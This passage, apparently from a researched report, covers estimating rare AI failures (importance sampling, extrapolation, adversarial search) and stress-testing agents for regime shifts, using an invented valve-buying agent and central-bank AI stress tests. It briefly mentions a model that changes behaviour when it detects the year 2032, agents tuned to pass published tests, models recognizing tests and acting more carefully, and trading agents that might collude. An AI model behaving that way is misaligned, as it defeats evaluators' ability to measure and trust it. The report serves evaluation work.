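The first attempts on the toxic prompts ruined the models. Most of the replies that Schwarzer and Niekum checked consisted of asterisks, so the accurate forecasts were worthless. A gentler version, which limits how far the risk scores can move, kept nearly all replies to ordinary prompts normal, reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

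The risk score is itself a proxy, so training could lower it without making the model safer. In the password game, the score covered only the first word of the reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. The model leaked the password in 388 of them before training and in none afterwards.

A more basic limit of the method is its training data, which included the rare attacks and had to be as large as the deployment being simulated. A developer with such data can train the model to handle the dangerous inputs in it, and then make good forecasts from small samples of similar inputs. If nobody has collected the inputs that score 12, this training cannot directly lower their scores.

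### Provoking failures and correcting for it

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the test and then corrects the count. The tester draws inputs from a distribution *q* that favours failures, instead of the ordinary distribution *p*, and counts each failure on an input *x* as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) of a failure. The total divided by the number of tests estimates the failure rate under *p*.

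Suppose one input in 10,000 is dangerous, and that dangerous inputs always cause a failure while other inputs never do. If the tester makes half of the test inputs dangerous, 1,000 tests produce about 500 failures, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated failure rate is 500 × 0.0002/1,000, which is the correct rate of 0.0001, with a standard error of about 3 percent of that rate. Ordinary testing would need about ten million inputs to be as precise.

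The difficulty is choosing *q* before seeing many failures. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) proposed an early solution for AI agents in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, using simulations of a racing car and of a humanoid that had to stay standing. The humanoid fell only once in about 110,000 attempts, so they trained a second network on records from earlier in the agent's training, when it failed more often, to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions.

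To search for a failure, their program draws many starting conditions, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails. To estimate the failure rate, it accepts each randomly drawn starting condition with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk, then weights the failures to correct for the uneven sampling. The square root gives the most precise estimate if the predictions are right.

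| Task | Ordinary attempts | Guided attempts | Times fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one crash (car) | 1,000 | 5 | 198 |
| Find one fall (humanoid) | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 |
| Estimate the crash rate | 11,000 | 750 | 14 |
| Estimate the fall rate | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 |

The numbers for finding a failure are medians over five agents. An estimate of the failure rate had to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95 percent of the time. The reduction in testing was much smaller for estimation because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first one it finds.

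Ordinary testing was also a poor way to choose between agents. Of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 never failed in the ordinary test, so a developer would have had no basis for choosing among them. Choosing by guided testing yielded a version that was more than three times as reliable.

The method assumes that the final agent fails in the same situations as its earlier versions. That is reasonable if later training only made those failures less frequent. But if the agent acquired a vulnerability late in training because it raised the score, the earlier records might not show it.

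### Importance sampling for language models

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to estimate how likely language models are to give harmful answers. They made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. They then sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to give it. This method produced estimates similar to those from ordinary testing with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

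Testing only a model's most likely answer can miss rare harmful ones. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave only their most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, each model gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of them. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests and Qwen to 64 percent.

An estimate that is accurate for one wording of a request can be almost useless after a small change in wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make a harmful answer more likely. For one request, the most dangerous rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19 percent.

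They also used 30 percent of the rewordings to forecast the highest risk among the other 70 percent, and the forecasts were accurate. But the split was random, so nearly every request probably had rewordings in both groups. The result is good evidence that the method can predict the risk from new wordings of familiar requests, but weak evidence that it can do so for new kinds of request.

Importance sampling can also give a precise but wrong answer. For the correction to work, *q* must give some probability to every possible failure, and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that estimates can collapse if that probability is too small. Suppose two kinds of dangerous input each make up one input in 10,000. A tester who knows about only one kind makes it half of the test and leaves the other as rare as before. In about 90 percent of tests with 1,000 inputs, the unknown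 kind doesn't appear, and the estimate is half the true rate with an apparent error of only 3 percent. If the unknown kind appears once, that failure has a weight of 1 and the estimate jumps to more than five times the true rate. The estimate is correct when averaged over many tests, but a developer usually runs only one.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many answers at once from the original model, so they don't need to build an unsafe one. They regularly move computation towards the unfinished answers that look most likely to become harmful. This method still depends on recognizing early signs of the failure.

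Agents that act over many steps make importance sampling harder, because the correction multiplies across steps. If the altered agent is twice as likely as the original to take each of 50 actions, the final weight is 1/2⁵⁰, or about 1/10¹⁵. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026), for example, uses importance sampling for a robot controller that fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs, so ordinary testing would need about 2,800 runs for each failure. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their method to conversations by simulating the user, but they tested only single replies.

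Schwarzer and Niekum point out that provoking many severe failures may also be dangerous, even in a test. Extrapolation doesn't require any severe failures.

### Searching without estimating

A developer who wants to fix failures may not need to know how common they are. An adversarial search looks for failures by using the result of each test to choose the next input. *ProbeLLM* (2026) aims to find as many distinct, recurring types of failure as possible within a fixed number of tests, with enough examples of each type to show the pattern. *ProbeAgent* (2026) extends the approach to agents, using tests that a computer can run and check.

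An adaptive search can find many failures that a fixed test misses. *CART* (2026) compared replaying a stored set of attacks on AI agents with a search that adapted to each agent's responses. The stored attacks caused almost no failures, while the search caused many in every model. Many of these failures involved malicious tools that the agent could call. Models that resisted attacks in plain conversation did not reliably resist them when using tools.

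The share of failures in such a search isn't a failure rate, because the search deliberately returns to whatever has already produced failures. Jones and colleagues add that a search may find failures too rare to matter in practice, and may miss common ones if it covers the wrong cases. A search that finds nothing is therefore reassuring only if it could have found the failures that matter.

### Why none of this supplies a missing regime

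While conditions stay the same, importance sampling is the best way to estimate a small failure rate, provided the tester knows roughly what the failures look like. Extrapolation needs less preparation and works when the dangerous inputs are more extreme versions of ordinary ones. Search is the most efficient way to find failures to fix. All three can be much better than waiting for failures to occur.

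None of these methods can estimate the effect of a regime that is absent from the inputs. Policy A loses money only when the regime shifts, so in a record without a shift, its ten worst results are all gains of 2 and there is no loss tail to extrapolate. LJM's alleged method of doubling its worst daily loss so far was a cruder extrapolation with the same weakness.

Importance sampling estimates the failure rate in the old regime, so it correctly gives zero weight to failures on inputs that never occur there, where *p*(*x*) is zero. A shift can also turn an old success into a failure on the same input, as with the agent that keeps issuing refunds after the airline has stopped them. No choice of *q* can reveal such a failure.

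*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests with today's inputs would never trigger the change, however many a developer ran. Hilton thinks examining a model's internal workings is more promising than sampling its answers, but the language-model experiments he describes used very small networks with one to four layers. To calculate a probability of failure, someone would still have to specify which inputs to consider, including some from 2032.

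These methods become useful again if someone supplies the new conditions. A tester who writes the airline's new policy into the simulation can estimate how often the agent breaks it, but the estimate doesn't include the chance that the airline will change its policy. Suppose an agent fails on one in a million requests under the old policy and 30 percent of requests under the new one, and the policy has a 1 percent chance of changing before next month. The agent's expected failure rate next month is about 0.3 percent, or 3,000 times what a perfect estimate from today's requests would show.

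## How could agents be tested for regime shifts?

Developers need to test an AI agent before a regime shift happens, which they can do by simulating one and measuring the loss. There is no standard procedure for this yet, but the failures of credit models, bank stress tests and driverless cars suggest what a good one would include. An invented example can show how it would work.

A factory uses 1,000 valves a week and loses $100 of profit for each valve it lacks. An AI agent buys the valves, and its developer rewards it for a low average cost. The cheapest supplier charges $10 a valve and a backup supplier charges $12. At first, the agent buys 800 valves a week from the cheapest supplier and 200 from the backup. After more training, it buys all 1,000 from the cheapest supplier and lets the account with the backup lapse. This saves $400 a week, or $20,000 over a 50-week working year. We will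 call the earlier version the backup agent and the later version the lean agent.

The cheap supplier has never missed a delivery, so the lean agent looks better on past results. Suppose that deliveries then stop for 10 weeks. Both agents keep two weeks' stock and notice the problem after one week. The backup supplier can replace all the missing valves two weeks after the backup agent asks. Until then, the backup agent's factory needs 3,000 valves and has 2,600 from its stock and the backup supplier's usual deliveries, so it loses $40,000. The lean agent needs six weeks to find and approve a new supplier. Its factory has no valves from the end of week two to the end of week seven, and it loses $500,000.

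| Valves plus lost profit | Lean agent | Backup agent |
|---|---|---|
| Year without a stoppage | $500,000 | $520,000 |
| Year with a 10-week stoppage | $1,000,000 | $560,000 |

These figures leave out small differences in the price of replacement valves. If *p* is the chance of such a stoppage in any year, the average cost is 500,000 + 500,000*p* for the lean agent and 520,000 + 40,000*p* for the backup agent. The two are equal when *p* is 20,000/460,000, or about 4.3 percent, so the lean agent has the lower average cost only if such stoppages happen less than about once in 23 years.

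### Measuring the damage without predicting the date

The factory's owner may have no idea whether the true chance is 2 percent or 8. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, separates what a tester can measure from what someone has to forecast. Let *R*₀ be a system's average loss in calm periods and *R*₁ its average loss in a crisis. If crises make up a share *π* of the training data and a share *p* of the future, then

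future loss − loss at the training mix = (*p* − *π*)(*R*₁ − *R*₀).

If the training data contains no stoppages but one future year in 20 has one, the lean agent will cost on average $25,000 a year more than in its record (0.05 × 500,000), and the backup agent will cost $2,000 more. The backup agent will then be cheaper by $3,000 a year.

Poudel tested how well one can estimate these quantities in advance, using 25 years of daily prices for ten stock indices. A statistical model sorted the days into calm and crisis by returns and recent volatility. Poudel trained five kinds of model on eight years of data to predict whether an index would rise the next day, then tested them on the following two years. A classifier that distinguished calm days from crisis days scored 0.93 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given the true share of crisis days in the test period, the formula's predictions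 had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the actual change in error. With only the information available beforehand, the correlation was 0.08, indistinguishable from zero.

Poudel concludes that crises are impossible to predict, though easy to recognize afterwards. I expect this is slightly overstated.

The classifier's success is unsurprising, because it used recent volatility as an input and crises were defined by high volatility. The advance estimate substituted the daily chance of entering a crisis for a different quantity, the share of crisis days over the next two years, so a better method might be more accurate. But eight years of prices contain only a few crises, so any estimate of how often they happen will be rough.

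A test can therefore focus on *R*₁ − *R*₀, the damage that a change would do, and leave *p* to a separate judgement. *Toward a Geopolitical Crisis Observatory* (2026) similarly proposes to diagnose when a society has become fragile instead of predicting the date of the next political crisis.

### Which conditions to test

The tester first lists the conditions that the agent's success depends on. For the purchasing agent, these include deliveries from the cheap supplier, accurate price lists, steady demand from the factory and an open port. The tester will find many of these conditions in contracts and records of the agent's tool calls. Comparing the agent before and after optimization also helps, because the changes are likely to include any exposure that raised the score. The purchasing agent, for example, increased the cheap supplier's share of orders from 80 to 100 percent.

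Testers can simulate the effects of disasters without listing every disaster that could happen. A fire, a strike and a bankruptcy all stop deliveries, for example, so one simulated stoppage can cover all three. The cause matters only if it changes something else, such as how long the stoppage lasts or whether it also affects the backup supplier.

Ten conditions, each either normal or at one of four levels of severity, still give nearly ten million combinations. Testing each condition alone takes only 40 scenarios, and testing every pair takes another 720. A developer can run all of these and use an automated search for larger combinations. Some conditions will be missing from the list, as government support was from the credit models of 2019, and running more combinations of the listed conditions won't test for them.

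### One change at a time, then several

Each scenario needs a control run that starts from the same position and differs only in the change being tested, as in Ye's tests of tool switching.

The tester should also decide when the change happens. In the example in *Admissibility Alignment* (2026), the agent's policy stays fixed while the simulated world has a 2 percent chance of turning adverse at each of 20 steps. This is a reasonable model of how adverse changes arise, but about two-thirds of the runs will not contain one. Forcing the change in every run gives more information for the same amount of computing, and the owner can account for the probability of the change afterwards.

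Severity should vary too, because a mild test can miss the difference between two agents.

| Length of stoppage | Lean agent's loss | Backup agent's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | $0 | $0 |
| 4 weeks | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| 6 weeks | $400,000 | $40,000 |
| 10 weeks | $500,000 | $40,000 |

A two-week stoppage costs neither factory anything, but it leaves the lean agent's factory with no valves in stock and the backup agent's factory with 400. If the stoppage continues, the lean agent's loss grows by $100,000 a week until the new supplier starts delivering, while the backup agent's loss stops growing after the third week.

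Some conditions do harm only in combination. Suppose approving a new supplier takes 12 weeks instead of six. This costs the lean agent nothing while the cheap supplier keeps delivering. But if that supplier stops delivering for 10 weeks, the longer approval raises the loss from $500,000 to $800,000, because the factory now goes without valves for eight weeks.

If both of the backup agent's suppliers buy their castings from one foundry and the foundry closes for 10 weeks, both stop delivering. The backup agent then has to find a new supplier as well, and its factory also loses $500,000.

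### Scoring the loss and timing the response

A purchasing agent's mistakes can be measured in dollars, but many agents' mistakes have no obvious price. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules and a language model's judgement to score how harmful each of an agent's steps is. It adds up the scores over the whole task and gives the worst outcomes the most weight. The method is meant to defend agents against attacks, but a regime test could use the same kind of score. Since the language model can misjudge severity, people should check the runs with the largest losses, and the scale shouldn't have a ceiling so low that a disaster scores the same as an ordinary failure.

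The test should also record how long the agent takes to detect the change. The clearest evidence of detection is an action, such as contacting another supplier. Suppose the cheap supplier's computer keeps confirming orders after deliveries stop, so the lean agent takes three weeks to detect the problem instead of one. In a 10-week stoppage, its factory loses $700,000 instead of $500,000. The delay therefore costs $200,000, but only $100,000 of the total loss occurs before detection. To capture the rest, the test also needs to record the time to recovery, which here rises from seven weeks to nine.

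An agent can detect every change quickly by reacting to everything, so a test has to count false alarms in the control runs against it. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) shows how a coarse score can hide false alarms. It compares two signals for deciding when a stock-picking model should stop trading, one based on the model's own health and one on the VIX, an index of expected market volatility. The model-health signal was right in seven of eight historical periods and the VIX in five, although each caught four of the five crises. But the calm period of 2018 counted as a success for the model-health signal even though that signal kept the model out of the market on 61.8 percent of days.

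Clear definitions of detections and false alarms help with testing. *ASRI* (2026), which describes a risk index for cryptocurrency markets, counts a crisis as detected if the index passes a threshold in the 30 days before it. It counts any day above the threshold as a false alarm if that day is more than 30 days from any crisis.

A detector that works well for one kind of change may also be poor for another. *Geometric Observables for Financial Regime Detection* (2026) compared several detectors on nine episodes of market stress. One was best in five, including the 2022 rise in interest rates, and another in the other four, including the COVID crash. A developer who tested detectors on only one kind of crisis could easily have chosen the wrong one for the next crisis.

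### Searching backwards from a disaster

The scenarios so far start with a change and measure the loss. The tester should also start with a loss and look for changes that could cause it, as banks do in reverse stress tests.

Suppose the owner needs to avoid having the factory idle for four weeks. For the lean agent, a search would quickly find that a six-week stoppage at one supplier is enough to cause this. For the backup agent, no stoppage at a single supplier would cause it, however long it lasts, but a six-week closure of the shared foundry would. The owner can then ask how likely such a closure is, or look for a backup that uses a different foundry.

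The search can find this only if the simulation includes the foundry, so someone has to check the simulation against real information about the suppliers. That may be the most expensive part of the test.

### Running many copies together

Suppose 20 factories use the backup agent and share the same two suppliers. When the cheap supplier stops, all 20 agents ask the backup supplier for another 800 valves a week, or 16,000 in total. If that supplier can make only 2,000 more, each factory gets 100. Once its stock runs out, each factory is short 700 valves a week and loses $70,000 a week until it finds another source. Testing one copy of the agent would have shown a total loss of $40,000.

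To catch this, the tester has to run the copies in one shared simulation, and should also count how often they fail together. If each of 20 copies failed independently in 10 percent of runs, ten or more would fail in the same run only about seven times in a million. Seeing that even once in 100 runs would be strong evidence of a common cause.

Financial regulators worry about this problem in markets. The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* (2026) reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that agents could make markets more volatile under stress if they all respond alike. Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, also raised the possibility of collusion between trading agents.

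### Tuning to the test, and recognizing it

If developers know the test scenarios, they can train their agents to pass them. Suppose a published test always cuts off the cheap supplier in week 20. An agent could learn to buy extra stock in week 19 and sell it afterwards, but remain just as exposed to a cutoff in any other week.

Tuning an agent in response to a test can make it safer, as when a developer restores the backup supplier, or it can only raise the agent's score. To tell which has happened, testers can publish the kinds of condition they cover but withhold the dates, severities and some entire scenarios. An agent that does much better on the published scenarios than on the withheld ones has probably been tuned to the published ones. Developers learn something from each result, even on withheld scenarios, so testers need to keep writing new ones.

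A harder problem is that a model may recognize a test and behave more carefully than usual. Barzdukas and colleagues cite reports of models reasoning about whether they are in training. A control run doesn't fully solve this, because a sudden supplier failure may itself make the situation look like a test.

For some exposures, though, it makes little difference whether the agent recognizes the test. The tester can start the simulation from the agent's real stock, contracts and supplier accounts. However carefully the lean agent behaves after the cheap supplier stops delivering, it still needs six weeks to approve a new one. The factory's real order book will also show that it buys nothing from a backup. Recognizing the test matters more when the exposure depends on how the agent responds, for example whether it believes false order confirmations. Testers then have to make the simulation realistic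 and compare the agent's behaviour with records of real disruptions.

Testers should repeat the test after every round of optimization. Suppose another round of training teaches the lean agent to keep one week's stock instead of two. Its ordinary costs fall again, so the usual evaluation shows an improvement. But a two-week stoppage, which used to be harmless, now costs $100,000, and a 10-week one costs $600,000.

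A developer could also include stoppages in training. *Tabular Deep Learning for Algorithmic Trading* (2026) recommends this approach for trading models, which then don't have to recognize a new regime while in use. Training on stoppages addresses the reason the agent dropped its backup, but the scenarios used can no longer serve as unseen tests.

### What robustness costs

Keeping the backup supplier makes valves 4 percent more expensive in an ordinary year. A developer whose customers compare agents on average cost may lose business to a competitor whose agent doesn't keep a backup. If stoppages are rare enough, those customers are right to prefer the competitor's agent.

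How much average performance an agent gives up for robustness varies a great deal. *Robustness in Sequential Decision Making under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) studied trained market-making agents, which earn money by continually offering to buy and sell shares. For Apple shares in 2019, a calm year, the robust version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.52, compared with 0.58 for the ordinary version, and its largest fall from a peak was less than half as big. However, one way of choosing the robust version sacrificed some average profit. The benefits were most consistent for heavily traded shares, so the result may not carry over to other markets, let alone to agents that control valves.

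Forecasting sometimes involves a trade-off between average accuracy and the risk of large errors. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) treats a model's improvement over a simple benchmark like an investment return. For near-term US economic growth, several machine-learning models reduced the average squared error more than a survey of professional forecasters did, but the professionals' improvement was much larger relative to the size of their bad misses. In a competition with 48,000 monthly data series, however, the models that were best on average were generally also best after adjusting for risk.

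Neither study can put a value on robustness in a regime outside its data.

### What to report

Combining all the scenarios into one score would bring back the original problem, because the score would depend on how much weight each scenario got. If the results are reported separately, the owner can use local knowledge, such as a rumour that the cheap supplier is short of money.

| Result | Lean agent | Backup agent |
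|---|---|---|
| Cost in an ordinary year | $500,000 | $520,000 |
| Loss if the cheap supplier stops for 10 weeks | $500,000 | $40,000 |
| Loss if both suppliers stop for 10 weeks | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Time until full supply returns, cheap supplier only | 7 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Valves left after a two-week stoppage | 0 | 400 |
| Share of orders with the largest supplier | 100% | 80% |

The report should include the loss at each level of severity and the 4.3 percent threshold. An owner can use the threshold without a precise probability, by judging whether a long stoppage is likely to happen more or less often than once in 23 years. If that is unclear, the owner may decide based on the possible loss of $500,000.

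The last two rows of the table describe exposures that haven't caused any loss. They belong in the report because they can change without affecting ordinary results. If the share of orders with one supplier rises from 80 to 100 percent after an update, the owner has a reason to ask why before a loss occurs.

Goulet Coulombe also recommends looking at how losses build up over time. One measure is maximum drawdown, the largest fall in cumulative gains from an earlier peak. Compared with the backup agent, the lean agent saves $400 in each ordinary week, then loses 23 years of those savings in one stoppage.

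### Official stress tests for AI

Most official proposals concern finance. In the best known, from January 2026, the Treasury Committee of the UK House of Commons urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to run AI-specific stress tests, so that firms could prepare for market shocks set off by automated systems (Insurance Journal, *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say*, 2026). The committee had found that neither body ran such tests for markets or for cyberattacks (Regulation Tomorrow, *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, 2026).

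Sarah Breeden replied for the Bank in April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). She rejects the committee's charge that the Bank was waiting to see what happened. She agrees that stress tests are a valuable way to understand AI's risks, but does not promise a separate AI stress test. She describes work to add AI scenarios to existing cyber and operational tests, an analysis of how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy, and simulations of whether trading agents would act as a herd.

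The simulations are the closest of these to a regime test for agents. In June, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Agents built on language models act as portfolio managers in an artificial market. BIS plans to compare them with agents that follow simple rules, and to study what causes any similar behaviour and whether the agents make a crisis worse. The project could test many copies under stress, but it had apparently published no results by late November.

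Other planned tests examine how the financial system would cope with trouble caused by AI, rather than how an agent copes with trouble. The Bank of England will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of how financial firms handle cyberattacks and disrupted services, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that the Bank was considering AI turmoil as the subject of its next system-wide exercise, which covers investors and asset managers as well as banks, but had not made a decision. The exercise already under way includes a fall in the value of AI companies.

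In November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control single agents and groups of agents. The Financial Policy Committee still considers the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, described in Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 46 percent of firms had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22 percent had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy. Supervisors may therefore still have time to test broadly autonomous agents before many firms depend on them.
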